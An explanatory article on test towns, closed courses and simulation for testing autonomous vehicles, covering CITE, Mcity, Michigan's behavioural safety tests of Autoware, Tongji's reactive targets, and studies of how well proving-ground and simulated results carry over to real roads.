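# Test towns and sandboxes for autonomous systems: what they show before deployment and what they leave out

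## What is a test town, and what is it built to do?

A test town is an unoccupied, instrumented site that reproduces streets, buildings or utilities so that engineers can try a new system without exposing the public to it. These systems include self-driving vehicles, the controllers that run traffic signals or water and power equipment, and networked devices for homes and offices. Developers of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) use software counterparts. Test towns are a type of closed course, or proving ground, which is any test track or site that the public cannot enter. The FBI also has a mock town. Toyota's Woven City in Japan is not a test town by this definition because people live there.

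### CITE: a town planned without residents

The Center for Innovation, Testing and Evaluation (CITE) in New Mexico was one of the largest test towns proposed. Pegasus Global Holdings, a technology company, announced it in September 2011. According to Physics Today's *Tech company to build innovative test town in New Mexico* (2011), the company planned a model of a typical American town, with highways, houses and commercial buildings both old and new.

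Machine Design's *CITE* gives the fullest account of the plan. City Lab, the central district, would have streets, a light-rail line, a downtown, a mall and several kinds of housing, enough for 35,000 people. Builders would follow New Mexico's building codes and equip the buildings fully, including appliances in the houses and an X-ray machine in the hospital. The town would also have a 10-megawatt power plant, a desalination plant, a waste-water works and outlying districts for testing energy, water and farming technology. Underground workspaces would let 350 staff and clients monitor the tests without interfering with them.

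Robert Brumley, who led the project at Pegasus, planned to build in old infrastructure rather than create a futuristic city, because most American cities are far from "smart" and he expected clients to be selling to those cities. In ASME's *An Urban Platform for Big Thinkers, Big Systems*, he described analog and digital telecommunications in copper, coaxial cable and fibre that would let clients connect new equipment to the old or replace the old step by step.

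Pegasus wanted the town empty mainly so that tests could fail without hurting anyone. Brumley told ASME that researchers could "get the bugs out of systems without any worry about safety". They could run a whole fleet of driverless cars and delivery trucks, or interfere with the radio spectrum and see how badly that affected the fleet. Machine Design lists other uses that residents would not tolerate. Makers of gunshot detectors could fire real weapons among echoing buildings at any hour, and security researchers could track a chemical agent as it spread through a downtown. Brumley told CNN that he also wanted clients to be able to work without disrupting everyday life. The town would normally have been empty, but researchers could have brought people in temporarily for experiments that needed them.

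Pegasus appears never to have built it. The state agreed in August 2011 to a joint feasibility study, although an earlier administration had rejected the project because Pegasus wanted too much financial support (Santa Fe Reporter, *Pie in the Sky*, 2011). In May 2012 the company picked a site near Hobbs, in the east of the state, and hoped to break ground by the end of June. It pulled out in July, citing problems acquiring the land (Associated Press, *Developers pull plans for New Mexico ghost town*). Local officials doubted this explanation. The county manager told Associated Press (2012) that Pegasus decided to look elsewhere when the county started pressing for details. No official had asked to see the company's finances, because it was not seeking public money at that stage.

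Luna County, farther west, then tried to attract the project. CNN's October 2015 report began with a city "rising from the sand", and Addady (2015), in *Welcome to CITE*, wrote of a city "being built", but the CNN report went on to explain that work could begin only once Pegasus had its commercial licences. Grant County Beat's *CITE project may take root in Luna County* reports that the developer still hoped to break ground. In July 2016 the project was in its "preliminary and planning phases", according to *CITE plans explained for proposed NM* (2016), a local news report reposted on the blog The Westerner. *Billion Dollar New Mexico Ghost Town*, an undated page from the radio station KLAQ, calls the place abandoned but also mentions a possible start in 2024, so it is weak evidence either way. None of these accounts describes any construction.

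Reports also disagree on the size and cost:

- The 2011 announcement put CITE at 20 square miles and $200 million.
- The Hobbs plan of 2012 covered 15 square miles and would have cost $1 billion. CNN gave the same figures for the later site.
- ASME reported 22 square miles, with $500 million to $600 million for the first phase and up to $1 billion in all.
- The Westerner's report has 33 square miles.

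Some of this spread may come from measuring different areas, since the plan included outlying districts and a buffer zone. But even for City Lab alone, ASME gives 400 acres and Machine Design gives six square miles, nearly ten times as much. CITE left no test results, but it did leave a clear statement of what developers hope to gain from an empty town.

### Mcity: a site in use

Unlike CITE, Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility in Ann Arbor, was built. It is far smaller than CITE was meant to be, covering 32 acres (a twentieth of a square mile), of which more than 16 are roads and traffic infrastructure. A test vehicle can drive on a 1,000-foot straightaway, access ramps, curves, a roundabout and a grid of urban streets, with several kinds of road surface and marking. The site also has pedestrian and railroad crossings, a bridge deck and an underpass. The buildings are mostly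 facades, and the tree cover is simulated.

The equipment falls into two groups, since some of it measures what happens and some of it makes things happen:

- Satellite positioning, with corrections from fixed base stations nearby, gives a vehicle's location to the centimetre instead of the metre. Testers can compare this record with the position that the vehicle's own software estimated.
- Roadside radios broadcast the state and timing of the traffic signals together with a map of the junction. They also forward the short safety messages in which equipped vehicles report their position, speed and heading. A log of those messages covers only the road users that carry a radio.
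- A control network gathers data on traffic activity from sensors around the site, over wireless, fibre and Ethernet links.
- Traffic lights, rail crossings and pedestrian signals respond to Mcity OS, the site's control software. A tester can operate them live or save a pattern and replay it, so the state of each signal is known in advance.
- Robotic targets are low platforms that carry a soft figure of a person and can reach about 50 mph. The tester sets the path, the speed and the event that starts the movement. Their purpose is to present the vehicle with the same event every time, not to measure its response.
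- Virtual vehicles exist only in software, but a real car on the track can interact with them in real time.

To learn why a vehicle braked late, engineers need the vehicle's own logs of what its sensors detected and what its software decided, because none of this equipment shows the reason.

The system under test is the vehicle, controller or agent whose behaviour the tester wants to evaluate. A scenario is a specified situation, with its setting, its participants and their movements. In an example from Mcity, a test vehicle approaching an intersection triggers a small human figure to cross at a speed the tester has chosen. Background traffic means the other vehicles and people around the system under test, whether real, robotic or virtual. In the Mcity example, it is a single figure on a platform.

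A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as types of road, speeds, weather and hours of the day. A test site may cover only part of it. Mcity limits vehicles to 25 mph in its urban area, unless a sign says otherwise, and to 45 mph on its simulated highway. It also forbids tests that deliberately make the tyres lose their grip. A developer of a car meant for motorways at 70 mph can test merging at reduced speed at Mcity, but has to go elsewhere to test high-speed braking or an emergency swerve on a wet road.

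### From simulation to the open road

A test town is one of a series of environments where developers test an autonomous system. They usually begin in environments they control completely and move towards ones they control very little.

In pure simulation, the road, the traffic, the sensors and the vehicle's motion are all computed. The driving logic may also be a model (model-in-the-loop), or it may be the actual driving software (software-in-the-loop), which is the only real component a pure simulation can include. The tester chooses every condition, can stage a collision without risk, and can run many tests in parallel.

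Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds a physical device, typically an electronic control unit, the small computer that commands a function such as braking. The device receives simulated inputs, which the tester still chooses, and acts on a simulated vehicle. The test can expose faults that depend on the device itself, such as a processor that responds too slowly.

On a closed course, the whole vehicle is real, and so are the road surface, the light and the weather. The tester controls the layout, the signals and the movements of everyone else on the track, but not when it rains or when the sun is low. Mcity's virtual vehicles combine this step with the previous one by putting a real car among simulated traffic, an arrangement engineers call vehicle-in-the-loop.

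Testing on a restricted public road involves people who have not agreed to take part. The tester limits their exposure by choosing the route, the hours and the top speed, often with a safety driver ready to take over, but does not control what other road users do.

Testing on the open road is open-world testing in the full sense. The system operates throughout its operational design domain, among real people and live systems. The tester decides which software to install and whether to keep the service running, but can't control what happens on the road and has to wait for unusual events.

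Developers can return to earlier steps. They may go back to simulation to reproduce a failure that happened on the street, and they may need new evidence from every step after a software update.

The names of these steps say only roughly what is real. "Hardware-in-the-loop", for instance, does not tell anyone whether the camera was physical. A more exact description comes from Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies. They divide a test set-up into six components and ask of each one whether it is real or simulated:

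- scenario, by which they mean only the road and the environmental conditions (the table below calls this "setting", because "scenario" has a wider meaning elsewhere);
- actors, meaning other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and how they behave;
- perception, meaning the sensors and the observations they supply;
- localization, the estimate of the vehicle's own position and state;
- actuation, meaning steering, braking, throttle and the physical motion that results; and
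- control, meaning the computer on board and the driving software it runs.

Applied to the sequence, the division gives the following typical pattern. Individual tests vary.

| Environment | Setting | Actors | Perception | Localization | Actuation | Control | What the tester controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated, or real software | Everything |
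| Hardware-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated | Usually simulated | Usually simulated | Usually simulated | Real | Everything except the device's own behaviour |
| Closed course | Real, on a purpose-built layout | Robotic, staged or virtual | Real | Real | Real | Real | Layout, signals, actors |
| Restricted public road | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real | Route, hours, speed |
| Open road | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real | Software, and whether to continue |

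An empty town has real roads, sensors and vehicle dynamics, but artificial actors. The actors are the main difference between the closed course and the public road. The two kinds of public road look identical across the six components, but they differ in how much the tester controls, which is not one of the six.

Real features of a test town can still be unrepresentative of a city. Vehicles at Mcity locate themselves using real satellites, but they may do so more easily than in a large downtown, because a facade probably blocks less of the sky than a street of towers does.

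### Sandboxes and regulatory sandboxes

Mcity OS comes with a small practice environment, Mvillage, which has one traffic controller, one traffic light and one roadside radio. Users can try commands there before they use the full site. Mvillage is a sandbox, meaning a physical or digital test environment designed to be cut off from live systems and people, although that isolation can fail.

A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, is a legal arrangement that lets a company try a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. It may not involve a closed environment. For example, a city could set up a regulatory sandbox on open streets by letting a firm carry paying passengers in driverless taxis for a year, on condition that the firm reports every collision to the regulator. A developer who tests the same taxi on a private track is also using a sandbox, but may need no special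 legal arrangement. A claim that a product "has been through a sandbox" could refer to either kind, so readers should find out whether the test was isolated to protect the public, supervised by a regulator, or both.

### Fidelity, the reality gap and predictive validity

Fidelity is how accurately a test environment reproduces selected properties of the place it stands for. A single site can have high fidelity for some properties and low fidelity for others. Mcity's robotic pedestrian, for example, has high fidelity for movement, because it can match the speed and path of a real child crossing a road, and the tester can repeat both almost exactly. But it crosses because a trigger fired. It does not hesitate, glance at the driver or turn back for a dropped ball, so it has no fidelity as a model of how a child decides to cross. Ten stops out of ten would show that a car can detect and brake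 for a body of that size at that speed, but not how it would deal with a child who steps out, stops and steps out again.

The reality gap is the difference between what testers observe in a simulation and what they observe in the corresponding real setting. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways it can spoil a test. If simulated conditions are easier than real ones, failures that would occur on the road never appear, and testers become falsely confident. Faults in the simulator itself cause false alarms, which lead engineers to spend time on defects the vehicle does not have. Both errors can also arise on a closed course wherever part of it is artificial.

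Predictive validity is how well results in the test environment forecast results in deployment. Matching totals are not enough to establish it. Suppose a car goes through 50 situations in a test town, later meets the same 50 on public streets, and fails five in each place. The failure rate is 10 per cent both times, but if the five failures on the street are all different from the five in the town, the test produced five false alarms and five cases of false confidence. A developer who wants to know which situations to fix needs the results to agree case by case, while an insurer interested only in the overall rate might be satisfied with matching totals.

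A crude test can have predictive validity, and high fidelity does not guarantee it. A foam figure looks little like a child to a person, but it is a good test of braking if cars that brake late for it also brake late for children. Results from a town with perfect asphalt and working signals may still be poor predictors of street performance if most failures on the street come from other people's behaviour. Lambertenghi and colleagues make a similar point about simulation, that including real-world content in a test does not by itself show that its verdict would match that of a physical test. Only 61 of their 235 studies reported measures from more than one of four families: what the sensors perceive, how the system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. Reporting measures from more than one family does not by itself establish which discrepancies change a test's verdict.

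## How is an autonomous vehicle tested in a mock town?

The University of Michigan, which runs Mcity, has developed a two-part test for self-driving cars. Testers can run it on the Mcity track or in a simulated copy of the site. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and applies it to Autoware, an open-source driving program.

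The tests are meant to measure what is called behavioural safety. A car whose sensors, brakes and software all work can still make poor decisions in traffic. If another driver cuts in, the car may detect the move but brake too late, or brake so hard that the car behind hits it. It may also have created the danger by staying in the other driver's blind spot.

The Driver Licensing Test puts the car in one situation at a time and checks how it reacts. In the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives whole laps in traffic, which also shows how often it gets into dangerous situations. The testers do not need to know how the car's software works.

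All of Autoware's scores come from the simulated Mcity. Liu and colleagues also drove two real cars on the track, but only to show that the method could work there.

### The Driver Licensing Test

The test's 14 scenarios cover the types of crash that make up 71.5 per cent of crashes in urban driving. In one, the cut-in, another car moves into the lane just ahead of the tested car.

Each cut-in case is defined by the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the manoeuvre begins. The testers can't set the tested car's speed, because its software controls it. The other car changes lane along a fixed curve at a constant speed, whatever the tested car does.

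Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic, to find out which gaps and speeds occur on real roads. For each cut-in, they calculated the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision. Ignoring reaction time, this is roughly the square of the speed difference divided by twice the gap. If a car cuts in 10 metres ahead while travelling 5 metres per second slower, the car behind has to brake at 1.25 metres per second squared. If the speed difference is 10 metres per second, it has to brake four times as hard.

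The required braking determines the risk level. Liu and colleagues compared it with how hard human drivers braked in the recorded cut-ins:

- trivial: within the gentlest 20 per cent of human braking;
- low risk: within the next 70 per cent;
- medium risk: within the next 9 per cent;
- high risk: within the hardest 1 per cent; and
- infeasible: harder than any of the recorded drivers braked.

The researchers left out trivial cut-in cases, which require little or no action, and infeasible ones, in which no car could avoid a collision. They divided the rest into a grid, with smaller cells where the risk was high, and took one case from each cell, which gave 46 cases.

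Autoware drove each case three times because both the driving software and the test system vary from run to run. A collision in any run failed the case, one failed case failed the scenario, and one failed scenario failed the whole test.

Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios and failed eight. The paper's introduction lists eight as passed, but the abstract and detailed results both list six.

| Scenario | Cases | Failed |
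|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 | 51 |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 26 |
| Another car merges into the roundabout | 74 | 55 |
| Another car turns right while the tested car goes straight | 72 | 39 |
| Another car turns left while the tested car goes straight | 57 | 21 |
| Another car cuts in | 46 | 14 |
| Tested car turns right | 37 | 11 |
| Car travelling the same way leaves its lane | 46 | 7 |
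| Tested car follows another car | 40 | 0 |
| Tested car turns left | 53 | 0 |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 |
| Tested car merges into the roundabout | 40 | 0 |
| Stopped vehicle partly blocks the road | 84 | 0 |
| Traffic signal | 40 | 0 |

Autoware failed 224 of 723 cases in total. The testers deliberately included a large share of difficult cases, so this failure rate is not an estimate of how often Autoware would crash in such situations on the road.

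The pattern of failures is more useful to a developer than the total. In seven of the eight failed scenarios, another road user moved into Autoware's path. Autoware stopped for every pedestrian at a crosswalk but hit most of those who crossed elsewhere. In one low-risk case, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, but Autoware did not brake until it was very close, and then only gently, which suggests a late decision as well as weak braking. In a harder case, with another car turning left, Autoware began braking within a second but failed mainly because it braked too weakly. Avoiding the collision required a deceleration of more than 4.3 metres per second squared, and Autoware never exceeded 3.

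A near miss counts as a pass. Autoware took 1.31 seconds on average to react at crosswalks, slower than three-quarters of human drivers, but still passed all 50 cases.

### The Driving Intelligence Test

The Driver Licensing Test can only find failures in situations that someone thought to include. In the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives laps of a route with a main road, signalised intersections and roundabouts, with no list of situations to work through. A lap ends when the car finishes it or crashes. The background traffic starts from different positions and behaves differently each time, so a developer can't prepare the software for a known sequence of events.

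A simulator called TeraSim generates this traffic. According to *TeraSim* (2025), the simulated vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists respond to one another and to the car being tested. The standard models for following a car and changing lanes assume that drivers do not crash, so Liu and colleagues added human error. Each simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring other vehicles, traffic lights or signs for a while.

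Liu and colleagues checked this simulated traffic by comparing its crash rate with Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in the records. The types and locations of the crashes also resembled those in Ann Arbor. However, they had used Michigan crash data to set the error probabilities, so the match mainly shows that they tuned the model successfully and does not test it against new data. They had no real-world data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at signals to compare with the simulation.

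At three crashes per million miles, a tester would wait a long time for anything to go wrong. The simulator therefore makes dangerous behaviour more common. At each moment it does the following:

1. It considers what each nearby vehicle might do next. It multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that the action would lead to a crash with the tested car.
2. It picks the vehicle with the highest total. If no vehicle poses a risk, the traffic carries on as normal.
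3. It makes that vehicle's dangerous actions up to 3,000 times more likely, subject to a ceiling. All the other vehicles continue to behave naturally.

The final crash rate gives less weight to crashes that the simulator made more likely, so that the estimate still refers to normal traffic.

A weakness of step 1 is that the simulator uses a model of a human driver, rather than the tested car, to estimate whether an action would cause a crash. If the car's software performs poorly in a situation that people handle easily, the simulator may not rate that situation as dangerous and may not produce it more often.

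Autoware drove about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers.

Part of the difference may arise because drivers do not report every minor collision, whereas the simulator records every contact, including those at less than 5 mph. This is unlikely to explain most of a thousandfold difference, but it makes the exact ratio uncertain. The result also does not apply to self-driving cars in general. Liu and colleagues say that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's.

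The laps also exposed specific faults. In a small roundabout, another car sometimes edged into Autoware's path as it entered. Autoware planned a new route around it, but the replanning triggered an error, and Autoware's car stopped and did not restart. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, so a test that repeated a few standard merges could easily have missed it. Liu and colleagues reported the fault to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

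Two other problems came from the way Autoware makes decisions:

- When it had the right of way, it did not slow down for an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path. This caused several crashes, and it may also explain some of the failures in the Driver Licensing Test.
- It stopped in the middle of an intersection on a green light to let a car pass from the side, although that car was facing a red light. The software predicted other cars' movements without considering the signals. Autoware's manual already listed this as a known limitation.

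Liu and colleagues excluded laps in which the simulation or the driving software behaved abnormally, such as when the car got stuck, so the crash rate does not reflect failures like the one in the roundabout. A stuck car can still cause serious problems on a public street, as when Cruise's driverless cars blocked intersections in San Francisco.

They also bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave it the exact position of every other road user. The crash rate therefore reflects how well Autoware makes decisions when it has perfect information. It excludes crashes caused by perception errors, such as a camera missing a pedestrian or the software mistaking a lorry for a bridge.

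### The runs on the real track

For the Driver Licensing Test on the track, Liu and colleagues used a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the Full Self-Driving software. They chose two scenarios, a car turning left across the Tesla's path and a child crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The other car and the child were dummies on robotic platforms that the Tesla could drive over.

The Tesla automatically set its speed to 20 mph on this stretch of road, and the testers worked out the test cases for that speed. They attached a satellite receiver to the car so that the platforms could move at the right moment. The test system sent no information to the Tesla, which had to detect the dummies with its own sensors.

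The testers had time for only five cases in each of the two scenarios, with at least one at each risk level. The Tesla passed all ten. Autoware had failed both scenarios in simulation, but it faced 90 cases in them instead of ten, so the results are not a fair comparison of the two systems. Ten passes are also weak evidence of safety, because a car that fails one case in ten would still pass ten in a row about a third of the time.

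For the Driving Intelligence Test, the team installed Autoware in a Lincoln MKZ. A full lap requires far more traffic than a few robotic platforms can provide, so the Lincoln was the only physical car on the track, and Mcity's simulator supplied virtual traffic. The Lincoln sent its position to the simulator and received the positions of the virtual vehicles. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still collided with it in the simulation, so nothing was damaged.

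Liu and colleagues report several laps and a variety of crashes, which they describe as consistent with the simulation. They do not give a crash rate for the track.

The real cars added physical braking and steering, which are hard to simulate exactly. The Tesla runs also showed that an independent tester can examine a commercial car without the manufacturer's help. The Lincoln runs tested less of the vehicle because the team again bypassed the perception software. The Mcity system can draw virtual cars into the Lincoln's camera images, which would test the perception software too.

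Neither method would work directly with the Tesla. Its cameras would record an empty road, so the testers would need a way to feed the virtual traffic into its software. An outside tester can therefore use robotic dummies with almost any car, but can add virtual traffic only if the car's system accepts outside data.

### Where the method came from: the Mcity ABC Test

The Michigan test has its origins in an earlier proposal by Huei Peng, then Mcity's director. Peng (2019), in *Mcity ABC Test*, wanted driverless cars to pass an independent safety test before they used public roads. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona the year before. The proposed test had three parts:

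- **Accelerated evaluation** concentrates on car following, lane changes and left turns, with more aggressive driving by others than a car would normally meet.
- **Behaviour competence** covers a wide range of situations. Peng listed 50, of which 35 suited Mcity and 16 suited slow shuttles on fixed routes.
- **Corner cases** push the car to the limits of its operational design domain. For example, a car that relies on cameras might have to recognise a black car on a dark night.

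Peng's plan relied entirely on track testing. Peng ruled out simulation because developers used incompatible simulators and guarded their software closely. Liu and colleagues instead based their test on simulation, which made it practical to run thousands of laps.

A follow-up paper introduced sorting cases by how hard the car must brake. In research on 107 drivers, braking stayed below 0.23g (where g is the acceleration due to gravity) in 99 per cent of slowdowns, below 0.41g in 99.9 per cent and below 0.65g in 99.99 per cent. Peng (2020), in *Conducting the Mcity ABC Test*, used these values and assumed reaction times to separate easy, moderate, hard and impossible cases.

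Peng also wanted testers to choose the cases at random and keep them secret. Every car would face the same number of easy, moderate and hard cases, but developers would not know the exact speeds and distances. Otherwise, they could tune a car to pass the test without making it safer in general. In the newer Driver Licensing Test, the cases come from a regular grid, and Liu and colleagues have published the code, so a developer could in principle prepare for them. The random traffic in the Driving Intelligence Test makes this harder.

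The earlier proposal was stricter about near misses. A car would fail if it came too close to another road user, even without a collision. Peng also proposed a star rating for "roadmanship", meaning driving that other people find normal and predictable. Observations of 2,000 left turns at one intersection suggested how such a rating might work. No driver turned when the gap in oncoming traffic was shorter than 3 seconds, and every driver turned when it was longer than 7.5 seconds. A car that waits for a much longer gap may be safe, but it holds up traffic and may provoke other drivers into taking risks.

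Mcity demonstrated seven of the 50 scenarios to policymakers and industry representatives in 2021. In one, the car came close to a pedestrian without hitting anyone. The University of Michigan's *First demonstration of Mcity's test concept for highly automated vehicles* reports that Peng used this scenario to explain that "being safe is not enough". The car might have braked so hard that it endangered the vehicle behind. The Driver Licensing Test's scoring counts only collisions, so it does not capture this danger.

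### Tongji University: physical traffic that reacts

Tongji University in Shanghai has tried to put more real objects on the track and make them respond to the car being tested. It launched a cloud-controlled test system in July 2024. Gabriella (2024) reports in *Tongji University launches world's first unmanned cloud-controlled autonomous vehicle testing system* that the system was benchmarked against Mcity and the Swedish test site AstaZero. The 2026 version controls dozens of traffic participants at once, according to City News Service's *Tongji University Unveils World's First Cloud-Controlled Autonomous Driving Test System*.

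Cars tested there face six dynamic scenarios, such as pedestrians or animals appearing suddenly in fog, or other vehicles merging in a roundabout. The fog is notable because in 2019 Peng thought a track with controlled weather for many scenarios would be too expensive to build. The description of the system comes from the university, and City News Service gives no test results.

*Real-world Troublemaker*, by the university's researchers (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail about smaller tests, in which moving platforms with vehicle shells receive instructions over a dedicated 5G network. A central computer tracks the tested car and continually adjusts each platform's path, aiming for the platform and the car to reach the point where their paths cross at almost the same time. The platforms must also move smoothly and obey traffic rules. Without those limits, the easiest way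 to create danger would be to drive a platform straight into the car, which would reveal little about how the car handles normal traffic.

In the developers' own measurements of left turns across oncoming traffic, the system produced 3.5 times as many safety-critical situations as traditional methods and reproduced the intended scenarios 65.2 per cent more accurately.

Zhang and colleagues criticise tests that combine a real car with virtual traffic, because complex interactions are difficult to model accurately. Physical targets only partly solve this problem. The tested car can detect them with its own sensors, but a computer still controls them, and they may not behave as they would with a human driver. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that combines the two approaches, with virtual or physical background vehicles that adapt to the tested car.

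Targets that react also make it harder to compare cars. In the Driver Licensing Test, the other car moves the same way however the tested car responds. At Tongji, a cautious car and an aggressive car may cause the targets to take different paths, so the two cars do not face quite the same test.

A newer Tongji method may reduce this problem by aiming for the same level of danger in each test instead of the same path. *Video2Track* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with videos of real traffic. An AI model identifies the road layout, the vehicles' movements and which vehicle went first. The system then finds a suitable place on the track and plans a similar encounter between the tested car and one other vehicle. It preserved the original interaction in 82.1 per cent of cases and successfully generated a scenario in 78.6 per cent.

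During the test, the other vehicle adjusts its path to reach the crossing point a chosen number of seconds before or after the tested car. The researchers tried four target values, and for each, the smallest time gap, averaged across runs, was within half a second of the target. A car at 20 mph travels about 4.5 metres in half a second, roughly its own length. Individual runs may have missed by more, so two cars tested at the same target could face noticeably different levels of danger.

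## Do mock streets match real ones, and do test results carry over?

To restage an encounter from a real street, testers need a road with the right shape. Tongji's Video2Track looks for one each time it recreates a video. In *How to Evaluate Proving Grounds for Self-Driving?*, Chen, Arief and colleagues (2019) similarly searched maps of three test sites for roads to fit 2,476 recorded encounters, and scored each site by how well the encounters fitted. The sites were Mcity, K-City in South Korea and Almono, Uber's test site in Pittsburgh.

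The three sites scored almost the same. A good score means that testers could stage an encounter there, but not that a car would respond to it as it would on a street. Two other teams examined part of that problem by repeating simulated tests with physical cars. Most results agreed, though some cars that passed in simulation failed the physical test.

### How well the roads fit

Chen and colleagues compared only the roads because roads are the hardest part of a site to change. A tester can move dummies, reprogram signals and bring in more cars, but can't easily add a motorway ramp.

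The encounters came from a University of Michigan project that put short-range radios in about 3,500 vehicles in Ann Arbor and recorded the paths of any two that came within 100 metres of each other. Chen and colleagues took 976 recordings longer than ten seconds and used a statistical model to split them wherever the pattern of driving changed, such as when a car went from keeping its lane to overtaking. This produced 4,126 short scenarios, and the team kept the 2,476 in which at least one vehicle's path was longer than 5 metres.

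For each scenario, a program slid and rotated the two vehicles' paths over the map of the site, keeping their positions relative to each other fixed. It started with at least 500 random placements, scored them, replaced many of the worst with copies of better ones, shifted them all slightly and repeated the process. The score of a placement is:

score = ½ × [max(0, 1 − D₁/L₁) + max(0, 1 − D₂/L₂)]

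L is the number of points on a vehicle's path, one for each metre. D measures how far the path is from the nearest road. A standard technique called dynamic time warping matches points on the path to points on the road, and D is the sum of the distances between matched points, measured in squares of a 2-metre grid. If a path has 50 points, with 40 exactly on a road and 10 one square away, D is 10 and the vehicle scores about 0.8. The program averages the two vehicles' scores and keeps the best placement it finds.

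A site's coverage is its average score over all the scenarios. Chen and colleagues then divided every site's result by Mcity's:

| Site | Area (acres) | Coverage | Coverage per unit of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mcity | 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| K-City | 88 | 0.994 | 0.362 |
| Almono | 42 | 0.986 | 0.751 |

Mcity's 1.000 is its score divided by itself, so it does not mean that every Ann Arbor encounter fits there. Before that division, all three sites scored about 0.85 for intersection encounters in which the two vehicles barely affected each other, since almost any crossing can accommodate these. They scored lower when the vehicles interacted strongly, because those encounters need particular kinds of intersection.

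Mcity did best at intersections with strong interaction, and for vehicles in different lanes or on different roads. It has ramps, roundabouts and intersections at various angles, whereas most of Almono's blocks are square and about the same size. Almono and K-City did slightly better than Mcity for two vehicles in the same lane because they have more room for long or fast encounters.

The differences in coverage are too small to rank the sites with confidence. Chen and colleagues chose the number of starting placements so that adding more would change the score by less than 1 per cent. Mcity's lead over K-City is 0.6 per cent, so it may come from the search rather than the roads.

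The figures for coverage per unit of land differ much more, but they mostly reflect the size of each site. Mcity has 36 per cent of K-City's area, and K-City's score is 0.362. This measure could help someone decide how much land to buy, but it is a poor guide for a developer who needs a long, fast road, because the extra land lowers a site's score.

There are also limits to what the comparison covers:

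- The maps came from OpenStreetMap, and the method reduced each road to a line. It ignored the number of lanes, the width of the road and its slope.
- Every scenario involved two vehicles. Pedestrians, cyclists, signals, weather and sight lines played no part.
- All the driving took place in Ann Arbor, where Mcity is. Recordings from Seoul or Pittsburgh might have favoured another site.

The study by Chen and colleagues shows which encounters a test site has room for. They say that their approach establishes "a strong link" between results at a test site and performance on public streets, but they did not test a car at any of the three sites, so the study has no data on that link.

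### From simulation to the track

Autoware's scores in the Michigan assessment came entirely from a simulated Mcity, so their value depends partly on whether simulated results would hold on the physical track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether simulated results carry over to a physical track at GoMentum Station, a 2,100-acre closed course in Concord, California. They used a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving program.

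The researchers first drove around part of the site, collecting laser scans and photographs. They used these to build a virtual copy detailed enough to include bumps and cracks in the road.

In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then continues. Three values could change:

- how long the pedestrian waits before starting to cross (7 to 15 seconds after the car moves off);
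- how far the pedestrian walks before stopping (4 to 7 metres); and
- how long the pedestrian stands still (1 to 3 seconds).

A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian at the 2.5-metre limit would be almost touching the car if they were in front of it, but would have more room at the side.

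A program drew the three values at random and simulated 1,294 cases, of which about 2 per cent were unsafe. The unsafe cases did not follow a simple pattern, so a tester choosing a few cases by hand could easily have missed them. Running all 1,294 cases on the track would have been impractical. About eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so the runs alone would have taken more than 200 hours.

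Fremont and colleagues therefore picked seven cases and ran them 23 times in total, with a dummy on a moving platform as the pedestrian:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and similar to other safe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The track results matched the simulation in 5 of the 8 runs that the simulation predicted would be unsafe (62.5 per cent) and 14 of the 15 it predicted would be safe (93.3 per cent). The other three unsafe predictions were false alarms. The other safe prediction gave false confidence, as the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy on the track, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

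These are percentages of runs, and several runs repeated the same case. The 62.5 per cent figure comes from only two cases, each run four times. One was unsafe in two runs and the other in three. If those proportions are typical, a tester who ran each case only once would have a one-in-eight chance of seeing both pass.

The agreement also depends on the exact safety limit. In one of the five unsafe runs, the closest distance was 2.44 metres. If the limit had been 2.4 metres instead of 2.5, that run would have passed and the agreement would have fallen to 50 per cent.

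Still, the simulation helped the researchers decide what to test. Both unsafe cases they chose from it were also unsafe on the track at least once, and in one run the car hit the dummy. But the researchers left out another group of unsafe cases, in which the pedestrian started late, because these were harder to reproduce with the track equipment.

### Why the track and the simulation disagreed

Some of the disagreement came from how the team ran the track tests. The platform could not start automatically when the car reached a certain point or after a set delay, so someone had to start a timer when the car moved off and then trigger the dummy by hand. Satellite positioning errors could also slightly shift the car's starting position.

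To separate such errors from faults in the simulation, Fremont and colleagues took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run again five times. Even with these timings, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the effect of a slight uphill slope. The maps that Chen and colleagues used also leave out slope, so a site could score well for road shape and still affect a car's handling differently from the street it represents.

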